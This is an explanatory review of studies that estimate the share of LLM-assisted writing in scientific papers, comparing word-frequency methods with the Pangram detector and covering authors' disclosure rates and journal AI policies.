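Siler took the full texts of articles from four publishers and counted how often marker words occur in each one. The 228 marker words had all become sharply more common after 2022. By this measure, 12% of articles showed LLM influence in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. The influence ranged from a few turns of phrase to articles written almost entirely by an LLM.

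The estimate comes from comparing two distributions of marker words per thousand words in each article, one from before ChatGPT and one from 2025. Articles varied in how often they used these words even before LLMs, so the earlier distribution is already spread out. The estimated LLM share is the part of the 2025 distribution that lies outside the earlier one.

Holzwarth and colleagues object that this method undercounts LLM-assisted articles. An article lightly edited with an LLM may contain no more marker words than a flowery article written by a human in 2020, so it is counted as human-written. If this happened to a quarter of LLM-assisted articles, a true share of 76% would be measured as 57%.

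Siler's figures are indeed lower, at a fairly steady proportion of theirs: 63% in 2023, 69% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. Differences between the publishers and the archive could also produce this pattern. The two studies agree closely on the trend, with both showing the share of affected papers more than quadrupling in two years.

LLM use is also high outside biomedicine. The blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) describes a study of excess words, which estimates that more than half of recent astronomy papers were written with LLM assistance.

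### What a detector finds

The lowest estimate for 2025 comes from Richard She's *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), which used the commercial detector Pangram on papers from 13 biology and general science journals. Pangram splits a text into overlapping windows of several hundred words and scores each one. It flagged at least one window in 12.4% of the 2025 papers. The analysis left out Methods sections, but including them would probably not have raised the estimate much, because LLM use is lowest there.

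Early detectors often misclassified human writing as machine text, but Pangram made no such errors on 1,000 papers from 2021. With a sample of that size, the false positive rate could be up to about 0.3%, which is far below 12.4%.

To check whether Pangram misses LLM text, Richard She removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from ten papers published in 2021 and had LLMs write a replacement from the rest of the paper. Pangram labelled every replacement that three of the models wrote as fully AI-generated. It gave the same label to seven of the ten abstracts, eight of the introductions and nine of the discussions written by ChatGPT 5.1, which OpenAI had just released.

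A further check used six papers, out of 5,077 from 2025, that Pangram had labelled as entirely AI-generated. Their senior authors had published 18 other papers that year, and Pangram detected AI text in 16 of them, compared with about two expected at the overall rate of 12.4%. Random errors wouldn't cluster in the same laboratories like this.

So the flagged papers probably contain LLM text, but the test provides little evidence about papers that Pangram didn't flag. In the test, an LLM wrote each section from scratch. Nobody checked how Pangram scores a human draft that an LLM has polished, or an LLM draft that a scientist has rewritten. Richard She noticed that intermediate scores had become more common in 2025 and suggested they came from LLM drafts that people had edited heavily. The word-based studies count such papers, but the 12.4% figure doesn't include them.

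Pangram flagged almost nothing in papers from 2022 to 2024, but Kobak and colleagues had found frequency gaps of 7% for 2024 abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and 10% in specialist Nature journals. The 13 journals in the Pangram study include all three and two of the specialist ones, so the choice of journals can't explain why one method found at least 7% and the other almost none. More likely, authors were using LLMs to edit their papers, which changed the vocabulary without making whole passages look machine-written.

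Detectors have found more LLM text elsewhere. Gross and colleagues also used Pangram, which flagged AI writing in 29% of the science and engineering dissertations that US students filed in 2026. Mathematics had the lowest estimates in the Stanford study, but that may be changing. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector for mathematical writing and applies it to one random proof from each paper in a sample from arXiv. By August 2026, it was flagging 17.6% of the proofs. It wrongly flagged 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT, or about one in 12,000.

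### Two answers for the same field

The Stanford team estimated the LLM share in computer science abstracts at 17.5% around the beginning of 2024. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) estimated about 35% for the same period. Both studies used arXiv, compared word frequencies with text from GPT-3.5, and tested their methods on mixtures of human and LLM text in known proportions. They differed mainly in what they asked GPT-3.5 to do.

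The Stanford team had an LLM write paragraphs from an outline. Geng and Trotta gave it real abstracts from before ChatGPT's release with the instruction "Revise the following sentences" and measured how much each word's frequency changed. In computer science abstracts, "significant" became twice as common after the revision, while "is" fell from 2.01 to 1.73 occurrences per abstract. Unlike most studies of marker words, theirs included words that became rarer as well as those that became more common.

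For example, suppose that "is" occurs 1.91 times per abstract in new papers, a drop of 0.10. If ChatGPT had revised every abstract, the drop would have been 0.28, so the estimated share is 0.10 / 0.28, or 36%. An estimate from one word is unreliable, so Geng and Trotta combined many words by least squares, a standard way of finding the single value that best fits a set of measurements. Words with a larger expected change have more influence on the result.

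The estimates were close to zero until 2023, as expected. For the newest papers, from October 2023 to early January 2024, they reached about 35% in computer science and between 10% and 20% in astrophysics and condensed matter physics. The increase in mathematics was much smaller.

Revising a text changes fewer words than writing it from an outline. Assuming that authors use LLMs to revise therefore gives a higher estimate of the share of LLM-assisted abstracts for the same shift in vocabulary. The Stanford team's test with restructured abstracts gives an idea of the size of this effect, because the method counted only about half of the text as LLM-modified. If all LLM use in early 2024 had been of that kind, an estimate of 17.5% would correspond to a true share of about 35%.

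The exact match is partly luck. Geng and Trotta's newest papers were on average two or three months older than the Stanford team's, and the Stanford estimate was rising by about 1.5 percentage points a month at the time. Doubling the Stanford estimate for those earlier months would give a figure closer to 27%. Even so, most of the difference between the two studies' estimates comes from the type of use each assumes. Neither assumption holds for all scientists, because some use ChatGPT to revise their text and others have it write from notes.

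Geng and Trotta's method also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. When they tested it on abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten using a more specific prompt, most estimates were too high. They therefore call their result "impact" instead of a proportion of abstracts. If authors' prompts changed the vocabulary more than the reference prompt did, the impact could exceed 100%.

### Two methods on the same papers

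In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak compared the Stanford method with Pangram on titles and abstracts from arXiv, treating review papers separately from other research. The table gives the Stanford estimate for all the text in each group and the share of abstracts that Pangram flagged, including those it rated only as possibly AI-written.

| Computer science papers | Stanford method, 2023 | Pangram, 2023 | Stanford method, 2025 | Pangram, 2025 |
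|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 6.2% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Review papers | 12.9% | 7.4% | 28.2% | 43.3% |

Pangram gave lower figures than the Stanford method in 2023 and higher ones in 2025. One possible reason is that authors moved from polishing their own sentences to letting an LLM write the abstract, which Pangram is much more likely to flag. Another is that newer LLMs use fewer of the words that the Stanford method relies on.

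Pangram had no false positives on papers from 2020 to 2022, but the Stanford method reported 1.9% LLM text in the research papers and 13.1% in the reviews. It evidently mistakes the ordinary style of human-written reviews for LLM text. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this with a formula from epidemiology that converts the share of people who test positive for a disease into the share who have it. The table shows the corrected Stanford figures.

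The 18.9% for research papers in 2025 is lower than the 22.5% that Liang and colleagues found for computer science in September 2024, but LLM use is very unlikely to have fallen. The correction lowers Elazar and Antoniak's estimate by less than two percentage points, but they also counted only adjectives, while the Stanford team used the full vocabulary for papers. The same method can evidently give estimates several points apart when its settings differ, so a trend is reliable only within one study.

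### How the estimates compare

The table's last column shows whether each figure is a lower bound, meaning the true share, as the study defines it, should be at least that high.

| Study | Corpus | Date | Unit | Method | Estimate | Lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | arXiv computer science abstracts | September 2024 | Sentence | Mixture model | 22.5% | No, but it misses much light editing |
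| Liang and colleagues | Nature portfolio abstracts | September 2024 | Sentence | Mixture model | 8.9% | No, but it misses much light editing |
| Geng and Trotta | arXiv computer science abstracts | October 2023 to January 2024 | Abstract | Word changes under one prompt | 35% | No |
| Liu and colleagues | PubMed Central, mainly introductions and discussions | End of 2024 | Sentence | Mixture model | 17% to 20% | No |
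| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | 2024 | Abstract | Frequency gap | 13.5% | Yes |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PubMed Central abstracts | 2024 | Abstract | Combined marker words | 31% | A bound the team treats as an estimate |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PubMed Central full texts | 2024; 2025; December 2025 | Paper | Combined marker words | 52%; 77%; 89% | A bound the team treats as an estimate |
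| Siler | Full texts from four publishers | 2023; 2024; 2025 | Paper | Overlap of distributions | 12%; 36%; 57% | In effect, yes |
| Richard She | 13 journals, without Methods | 2025 | Paper | Pangram | 12.4% | In effect, yes |
| *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* | arXiv computer science abstracts, without reviews | 2025 | Abstract | Pangram | 23.3% | In effect, yes |
| Gross and colleagues | US science and engineering dissertations | 2026 | Dissertation | Pangram | 29% | In effect, yes |
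| *SnapJudge* | Proofs in arXiv papers | August 2026 | Proof | Detector for mathematical text | 17.6% | In effect, yes |

The Stanford estimate for the Nature portfolio, 8.9%, is a tenth of the 89% that Holzwarth and colleagues found for December 2025. Their other results split this difference into three steps. For 2024, the share was 8.9% for sentences in Nature portfolio abstracts and 31% for whole abstracts in PubMed Central, which is 3.5 times as high. It was 52% for full papers, 1.7 times the share for abstracts. By December 2025, the share for full papers had risen to 89%, another factor of 1.7.

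The last two factors depend on the order of the steps, because no share can exceed 100%. If the change of date comes first, it accounts for a factor of 2.2 and the full text for only 1.3.

The first step combines several differences, which Liu and colleagues help to separate. Using the Stanford method, they got estimates for sentences in PubMed Central that are about twice the estimate for the Nature portfolio, so the choice of journals seems to explain a factor of about two. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from counting abstracts instead of sentences and from detecting lighter editing. This split is rough because they studied mainly introductions and discussions, not abstracts.

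The choice of what to count as one text affects the results most when the texts are long. For 2024, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 21% of random extracts but 52% of full papers from the same archive. They chose the marker words separately for extracts and full papers, which may explain part of the difference, but most of it is probably because full papers are longer.

Some studies report a minimum and others an estimate, which explains differences of up to a factor of 2.3 between their results. For biomedical abstracts in 2024, the minimum is 13.5% and the estimate is 31%. The Stanford team's estimates differ from Geng and Trotta's by a factor of two, mostly because the two teams used different prompts to generate the reference text. The field matters at least as much as either of these choices, since the Stanford estimates for computer science and mathematics differ by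 a factor of three.

Pangram flagged 12.4% of 2025 papers, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 77% for the same year, and this difference is the hardest to break down by cause. Some of it comes from the 13 journals, several of which are very selective. Most of the rest probably comes from editing that changes a few words in a paper without producing any passage that Pangram would flag. The unit and date can't explain the sixfold difference, because both figures are shares of papers from the same year. A general disagreement between detectors and word counts can't explain it either, because Pangram and the Stanford method gave 23.3% and 18.9% on the same research abstracts.

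## Can word counts be trusted as writing changes?

Every estimate from word counts since November 2022 has to assume how scientists would have written without LLMs, because nobody can observe it. Plausible errors in that assumption are small compared with the estimated rise in LLM-written text in computer science up to September 2024, but they can change an estimate for 2025 or 2026 by more than 20 percentage points.

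### The missing background rate

Estimating LLM use from word counts requires an assumption about the background rate, which is how often a word would appear today if nobody wrote with an LLM. Liang and colleagues measured human word rates in papers from 2020 and applied them unchanged to papers up to 2024. In biomedicine, Kobak and colleagues and Holzwarth and colleagues instead extended each word's earlier trend. Nobody can check either choice directly, because no large collection of recent papers is known to be free of LLM text.

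The imaginary word A from the worked example of the Stanford method illustrates the possible error. It occurs in 0.1% of human sentences and 1.5% of LLM sentences. If human authors have started using it in 0.15% of their sentences and the researcher doesn't know, an estimate of 20% LLM sentences should have been 17%, and an estimate of 5% should have been 1.5%.

### Language was already changing

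Peter Coles, who edits an astrophysics journal and blogs as telescoper, objects to the assumption that LLMs caused every change in vocabulary after 2022. Language was changing long before then, and Coles would like to see a control that compares, say, 2006–2010 with 2011–2015. If similar changes appeared between those periods, the recent ones would be weaker evidence of LLM use.

Researchers in other fields have run controls of this kind. Kobak and colleagues repeated their analysis for every year from 2013 and found no comparable change in style words before ChatGPT. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, ran placebo tests on 398,296 abstracts. Each test treated a year before ChatGPT as if LLMs might have affected it, predicted its word frequencies from earlier years and measured how far the actual frequencies exceeded the prediction. This false excess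 was between 0.1 and 2.2 percentage points for single words and at most 2.9 for a large set of words. In abstracts from 2026, the same set showed an excess of 33 points.

The longest record comes from CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. They compared papers from 2024–2026 with those from the previous three years, then made the same comparison for 37 earlier pairs of three-year periods, including those Coles asks about. On 12 of 14 measures, such as word length and variety of vocabulary, the recent change was the largest in the conference's history.

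But the CHI papers also give Coles some support. Authors submitted their papers for the 2024 conference in September 2023, so those were the first that ChatGPT could have influenced much. In the statistical model, word length starts rising in 2022, and the share of long words in 2021. Verbs that other researchers had linked to LLMs appeared in 6% of titles in 2021, up from a typical 1.6% between 1990 and 2018. Kosch and colleagues conclude that LLMs sped up a change that had already begun.

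Most of that change still came after 2023. The typical average word length was 5.3 letters in 2020, 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. But a background rate based on papers from before 2020 would not include any change that human authors began in 2021, so the method would count that change as LLM text. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021 and has more than doubled in size since, so new rules and new authors may account for part of the shift.

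### Well-known marker words fade

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked word use in the arXiv abstracts of about 1.3 million papers. The four words that the Stanford team had singled out as typical of LLMs, including "intricate" and "pivotal", began to decline in April 2024, when the first version of the Stanford study went online. "Delve" also declined, while "significant" kept becoming more common, and "is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to remove, kept becoming rarer.

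Geng and Trotta think the decline happened because authors had learned which words looked suspicious and were removing them. Other researchers had attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but the decline started before then. The words that kept becoming more common were also too ordinary to make a reader suspect an LLM. Authors could even have the LLM avoid the suspicious words for them. When Geng and Trotta told a small version of GPT-4o to avoid the four words while revising abstracts, it used them less but didn't drop them entirely.

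By 2026, some marker words had fallen back to about their earlier rates. In CHI papers, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026. Tracking that word alone would suggest that CHI authors had stopped using LLMs. But "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years. Of 17 published marker words, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 were still at least double their earlier level in 2026.

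Newer models probably explain part of the later decline. GPT-5 is much less likely to use "delve" than the early GPT models were. In Lee's Korean abstracts, the typical words also changed between 2025 and 2026, as new generations of models came out. The best-known lists of marker words are in English, so Korean authors probably had less reason to avoid Korean marker words.

Grant applications show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted 68 marker words and phrases in 221,425 summaries of funded projects. After ChatGPT's release, they became 52% more common at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and 27% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In recent quarters they have fallen well below their peak at the NSF and UKRI but are still rising at the NIH. Applicants to all three can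 use the same models, so new models alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Other possible reasons are the mix of subjects, applicants' awareness of the markers and incomplete recent data. Naser concludes that the marker rate is "not a stable instrument".

### Do people pick up the words themselves?

Scientists who read a lot of LLM prose may start to write like it, which would raise the estimates even if they didn't use an LLM to write. Researchers can test this by studying unscripted conversation, because people can't paste ChatGPT's words into it.

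In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since updated), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. They predicted how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than predicted, but it later fell to 15% below the prediction. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

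The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used, for example, "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. So people copy a chatbot's vocabulary, at least for a few minutes and for everyday objects.

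The effect in speech is small compared with the change in writing. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected in biomedical abstracts from 2024, and a 44% increase would explain very little of that. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, also found a weaker effect than in writing and concluded that the increase in writing may come largely from people using LLMs as tools. It added that some of the words may have been spreading anyway.

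A 44% increase is close to the 50% increase in the example with word A, which made the estimate about three points too high. If scientists changed their own vocabulary as much as podcast speakers did, estimates would be too high by roughly that much for the most typical LLM words and by less for the rest. Scientists may pick up more from the papers they read than podcasters do from ChatGPT, but nobody has measured this.

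### An estimate that lets the markers fade

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tried to account for these problems in their estimate. They measured how often 38 marker words appeared, relative to length, in the main text of each of 207,111 astronomy papers posted to arXiv between January 2015 and June 2026. Their method is a mixture model like the Stanford one, but it sorts papers rather than sentences into two groups. In the model, assisted papers use marker words at some multiple of the background rate, and that multiple can change over time.

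Word counts alone can't determine both the share of papers that are LLM-assisted and how much more often those papers use marker words. If marker words appear at 1.5 times the background rate across all papers, every paper could be using them at that rate, or a quarter of the papers could be using them at three times the background rate and the rest at the background rate. Saad and Ting therefore needed papers they knew were LLM-assisted. They searched for papers whose authors declared that they had used an LLM in the writing, read each statement to remove false matches, and found 392. These papers show how common marker words are in assisted prose and how that changes from year to year.

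After 2020, the background rate is an assumption here too, so they tried three. The first continues the growth in marker words from before 2020 at the same percentage rate. The second keeps the background at its 2020 level. The third lets it drift as much as ten neutral words such as "galaxy" and "observed" did. The first gives the lowest estimates, and Saad and Ting use it for their main results:

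| Papers posted | LLM-assisted share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 17–23% |
| 2025 | 54% | 46–62% |
| First half of 2026 | 87% | 77–95% |

The intervals don't include uncertainty about the background. For 2025, the other two assumptions raise the estimate by up to 26 points, to about 80%. As in the biomedical studies, a paper counts as assisted even if an LLM only polished its language. Nearly all the authors who declared LLM use described it as help with grammar, clarity or language editing.

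In the main model, assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the background rate in early 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. The number of assisted papers grew over the same period, and a method that kept the multiple at 3.5 would have missed much of the recent growth.

Part of this drop from 3.5 to 1.5 may come from dividing by a larger assumed background rate. In 2026, marker words were apparently still about 2.5 times as common as before 2020. If 87% of papers were assisted and used them at 1.5 times the background rate, the average across all papers would be only about 1.4 times the background. Both figures can hold only if the background had grown to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. That is a lot of growth to expect from human authors alone, so the 54% looks conservative.

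Coles's control would help here. The catalogue that Saad and Ting used goes back to 1992, so someone could fit the model to papers from 2006–2010 and see how well it predicts marker words in 2011–2015. Coles worries that arXiv now receives many more papers, but the model uses rates, which more papers alone wouldn't bias, though a change in who writes them could.

The weakest assumption is that authors who declare LLM use write like those who use an LLM without declaring it. Fewer than one in a hundred papers include a declaration, and the two groups could easily differ. Authors who stay silent may be more careful to remove telltale words, or they may let the LLM write more of the text. The 2025 estimate rises by 22 points if declared papers contain twice as many marker words as undeclared assisted ones, and falls by 4 if they contain half as many. The estimates for the early years also depend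 on only 26 declarations in 2023 and 38 in 2024.

Saad and Ting tested the model by adding extra marker words to a known share of real papers from before 2020, and the results were encouraging. With a multiple of 1.5, the hardest case, the average estimate was within six points of the truth whenever at least 15% of papers were assisted. But they gave the model the correct background rate, so the tests don't address the main uncertainty. In the variants they tried on real papers, the estimate for 2025 never fell below 36%.

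### Longer papers contain more words

Saad and Ting also criticise the method of Holzwarth and colleagues, who check only whether a text contains at least one marker word. A longer paper is more likely to contain any given word by chance. In Saad and Ting's astronomy sample, the typical main text grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025.

If authors use a word once per 10,000 words, both before and after LLMs, a 4,500-word paper has a 64% chance of not containing it (0.9999^4500). For a 6,400-word paper, the chance is 53%. If papers grow from the first length to the second, papers without the word become 17% rarer, even though nobody's style has changed. The formula that Holzwarth and colleagues use would then give a false estimate that 17% of papers were LLM-assisted. For a set of words with a combined rate of four per 10,000, the false estimate would be 53%.

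In practice the error should be smaller, because their method extends the trend from earlier years. If papers had been getting longer at a steady pace, the trend would already include much of the effect. But when Saad and Ting applied the method to the ten neutral astronomy words, it gave 51%, slightly more than the 47% for the marker words. Paper length may not be the only cause, because nearly every astronomy paper contains a word like "observed" or "sample", and the method is unreliable for words that common.

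They also analysed random 255-word extracts, as well as whole papers and sections, which is a good reply to the criticism because extracts don't get longer when papers do. This protects the estimates based on extracts, such as the 68% for Discussions in December 2025, from changes in paper length. The estimate for abstracts is only partly protected, because about half of all abstracts are shorter than 255 words and were analysed whole.

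The estimates for whole papers, including the 89% for December 2025 and all the country figures, don't have this protection, so they are too high if biomedical papers lengthened faster after 2022 than before. They can't be far too high, though, because a paper with an LLM-edited Discussion is an LLM-assisted paper. If 68% of extracts from Discussions show signs of LLM use, at least 68% of papers must too. This minimum is only as reliable as the background rates for the extracts, which are also extrapolated.

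Saad and Ting argue that paper length explains why estimates have been so much higher for full texts than for abstracts, and that the two agree once the method counts uses per word. But their preprint gives two different estimates for abstracts in 2025, 61% and 75%, compared with 54% for the main text, so the abstract figures are less certain than their argument suggests.

### The Stanford figures, and using the method today

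Paper length doesn't affect the Stanford estimates, because the method checks which words appear in each sentence, not in each paper. Longer sentences could affect them, but the average sentence in a typical CHI paper had 22.8 words in 2020 and 22.9 in 2023.

The background rate is a more serious concern. Liang and colleagues kept it at its 2020 level. This is much like the second of Saad and Ting's assumptions, which gives the highest estimates in astronomy. In computer science, the false positive rate was still only 2.4% in November 2022, so human vocabulary would have had to change far faster over the next 22 months than it had before to explain a rise of 20 points. The rise in mathematics and the Nature portfolio was much smaller, and a good part of it could be due to human authors picking up LLM words, if they did so about as much as podcast speakers did.

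The fading of marker words would instead lower the estimates, but it can have affected only the end of the series, because the best-known markers began to decline in April 2024, six months before the data end. Fading may have contributed to the slower growth in the computer science estimate. The effect is probably modest, because the method uses thousands of words, including common ones such as "is" and "are" that kept changing in frequency.

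Applying the method to papers from 2026 would be much riskier. A team could replace the GPT-3.5 reference text with text from current models, but it couldn't update the human rates the same way, because the last text certain to predate ChatGPT is now four years old and the 2020 papers are six years old.

A team could at least measure ordinary drift over a gap that long by fitting the method to arXiv papers from 2016, running it on papers from early 2022 and checking how much LLM text it wrongly detects. This test would not account for LLM vocabulary that people have since adopted in their own writing. Papers that declare LLM use could provide more realistic reference text than prompted output, if their authors are typical. Without calibration of this kind, a lower estimate for 2026 than for 2024 could mean only that LLM text had become harder to recognise.

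## Do authors disclose LLM use, and do rules change it?

Most authors who write with an LLM don't mention it in the paper. The Stanford team read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed LLM use in the writing. Most leading journals now allow LLM-assisted writing if authors disclose it, but the research so far can't show whether these rules change what authors do.

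### How many papers disclose it

Liang and colleagues chose the 200 papers at random from arXiv and inspected them by hand. Two disclosed LLM use, or 1%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 3.6%. The team estimated that LLMs had modified 17.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts that month, or about 15% after subtracting false positives. If LLMs had rewritten every sentence of the abstracts they modified, about 30 of the 200 papers would be affected. So at most about one in 15 LLM-assisted papers disclosed it, and probably fewer, because the modified sentences are likely to be spread over more papers.

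Saad and Ting found declarations of LLM use in 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025. They estimate that 54% of that year's papers were LLM-assisted, which is about 66 assisted papers for every declaration. Their program looked for a sentence that named an LLM, mentioned writing or editing, and made clear that the authors had used it. Of the 546 sentences it found, they threw out 33, including 13 in which the authors denied using an LLM.

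Saad and Ting checked for declarations their program had missed by having an LLM search the end of 150 papers in which the program had found none. The LLM found none either, and they conclude that nearly all papers without a detected declaration really lack one. But with zero found in 150, the program could still be missing declarations in up to about 2% of papers, more than twice the disclosure rate they report. The check also covered only the last 3,500 characters of each paper, so it could have missed a statement in a methods section. The true disclosure rate could be close to 3%, which would still be only about one in 20 LLM-assisted papers.

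The rate is much higher in biology, where 17% of preprints acknowledge LLM use, according to Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI. Almost as many preprints acknowledge LLMs as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This comparison suggests that the 17% includes LLMs used for research as well as for writing. If so, it counts a biologist who thanks ChatGPT for help with data analysis, while the 0.81% for astronomy excludes that kind of use. The figures also come from different fields and dates, so the gap doesn't show that biologists who write with LLMs are 20 times as likely to disclose it.

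Disclosure rates at medical journals fall in between. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters, which found that between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use when they submitted manuscripts to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. These authors disclosed it to the journal, and readers may never see a statement made on a submission form or in a cover letter.

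*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports the lowest disclosure rate. Of the 75,172 papers it examined that were published since 2023, 76 disclosed AI help with the writing.

| Papers | Date | What counts as disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited journals (He and Bu) | 2023 to early 2025 | AI help with writing, in the methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
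| arXiv astronomy (Saad and Ting) | 2025 | LLM help with writing or editing | 0.81% |
| arXiv computer science (Liang and colleagues) | February 2024 | LLM use in writing | 1% |
| JAMA Network and BMJ submissions | Reported January 2026 | AI use in preparing the manuscript | 3.3% to 5.7% |
| Biology preprints (Abrishami) | Reported 2026 | LLM use, apparently of any kind | 17% |

Disclosure is also becoming more common. Saad and Ting found 153 declarations for all of 2025 and 175 for the first half of 2026. If astronomers posted papers at the same pace in both years, the rate rose from 0.8% to about 1.9%. Saad and Ting write that the gap between use and disclosure isn't closing, and it is growing in percentage points. As a ratio, though, it seems to have narrowed, from one declaration per 66 assisted papers to about one per 47.

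According to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of arXiv mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The August figure is higher than the 17.6% of proofs in arXiv papers that the *SnapJudge* detector was flagging by the same month, but the two numbers measure different things, since a mathematician can get an idea for a proof from an LLM and write it up alone. Still, mathematicians evidently do report AI use in large numbers, at least when it helped with the mathematics. The rise since April could reflect more use, more willingness to mention it, or both.

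### What researchers say in surveys

Researchers report far more LLM use in anonymous surveys than in their papers. The journal *Nature* surveyed about 5,200 researchers in 2025, and 28% said they had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. In a mid-2025 survey by Wiley, a large academic publisher, over 70% said they used AI for writing assistance.

Much of the difference between 28% and 70% probably comes from how the questions were worded. "Writing assistance" could cover emails, grant applications and translations, whereas the 28% in *Nature*'s survey had edited a research paper with AI. Earlier surveys varied just as much. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) cites one in which 31% of postdocs reported using LLMs and another in which 76% of academics reported using generative AI in some form. Who answers also matters, because people interested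 in AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

Even an anonymous survey may underestimate LLM use. Bao and colleagues point out that people may hide their use of tools that their institution or country hasn't approved. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 were LLM-assisted. They see support for their result in a 2025 survey in which 71% of researchers used AI for writing, 王 reports. They too think the true share may be higher than respondents admit.

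Surveys count people rather than papers, so dividing a disclosure rate by a survey result would be misleading. A researcher who tried ChatGPT only once counts toward the 28%, and a paper with six authors is LLM-assisted if any one of them used an LLM on the text. But the gap between reported use and disclosure is too wide for this to explain it. If the 28% had edited only one in ten of their papers with AI, and wrote as many papers each as other researchers, about 3% of all papers would be AI-edited. That is more than three times the share of astronomy papers with a declaration.

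### From bans to disclosure rules

Some of the first rules were bans. Liang and colleagues recount that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibited LLM-generated text in papers for its 2023 meeting unless it was part of an experiment, and that the journal *Science* prohibited it too. *Science* changed its policy later in 2023. He and Bu note that it now allows AI assistance with writing as long as authors declare it.

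Most of the profession settled on the same two rules, that an AI can't be an author and that human authors must declare its use. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, both adopted these rules in 2023. Large publishers, including Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, rewrote their instructions to authors. Elsevier's policy, announced in August 2023, included suggested wording for the declaration.

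He and Bu checked the rules of 5,114 journals in January 2025:

| Rule for authors | Journals |
|---|---|
| AI allowed, disclosure required | 3,556 |
| No rule found | 1,529 |
| AI prohibited | 27 |
| AI allowed, disclosure not required | 2 |

When He and Bu checked again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%. Bans remained rare, and their wording can be less strict than the word "ban" suggests. The *Annals of Mathematics*, which He and Bu count among the 27 journals with bans, "does not consider papers generated using AI products". That seems to allow an author to write a paper and then have an LLM correct the English.

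The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* is one of the two journals without a disclosure rule. According to the journal, it doesn't ask authors whether they used AI because its editors have no consistent way of checking.

In January 2023 the preprint server arXiv told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI in line with the standards of their field. Among the main AI conferences, ICLR required authors to disclose any LLM use in papers for its 2026 meeting, while NeurIPS in 2025 didn't require a declaration from authors who had used an LLM only for writing or editing.

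The organisation openRxiv, which runs bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, focuses on responsibility. Its *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), published in October, sets out eight principles, none of which requires authors to disclose AI use. Authors must be real people whose identity the servers can verify, and they must be affiliated with an organisation that can handle misconduct allegations. If they use AI, they must review the results and contribute intellectually to the interpretation. Staff may reject a submission that shows signs of neglect, such as many invented references or a discussion section written entirely by AI. According to openRxiv, the aim is not to penalise AI use, which it considers especially helpful to non-native English speakers.

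Critics think the usual disclosure rule requires too little. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped. AI now helps some researchers decide what to study, and readers can't learn this from a sentence in the acknowledgements. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of such choices as they work, so that others can check them.

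### Do journal policies make a difference?

The largest study of the question is by He and Bu, and it later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It covers 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their subject in Journal Citation Reports, a commercial ranking. He and Bu grouped together the 3,585 journals with any AI policy and compared them with the 1,529 without one. They estimated the monthly share of AI text in each group's abstracts by applying the Stanford method, with adjectives only, to 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025.

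The share rose similarly in both groups after 2022. He and Bu found no statistically significant difference between the groups' monthly growth rates (p = 0.72). Two other word-based methods gave nearly the same trend. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, also gave a similar trend, though the match was less close and the sample was only 30 abstracts a month.

This is good evidence that AI writing spread through both kinds of journal. He and Bu acknowledge that it doesn't show that policies have no effect, although their title claims that policies "fail to curb" AI writing.

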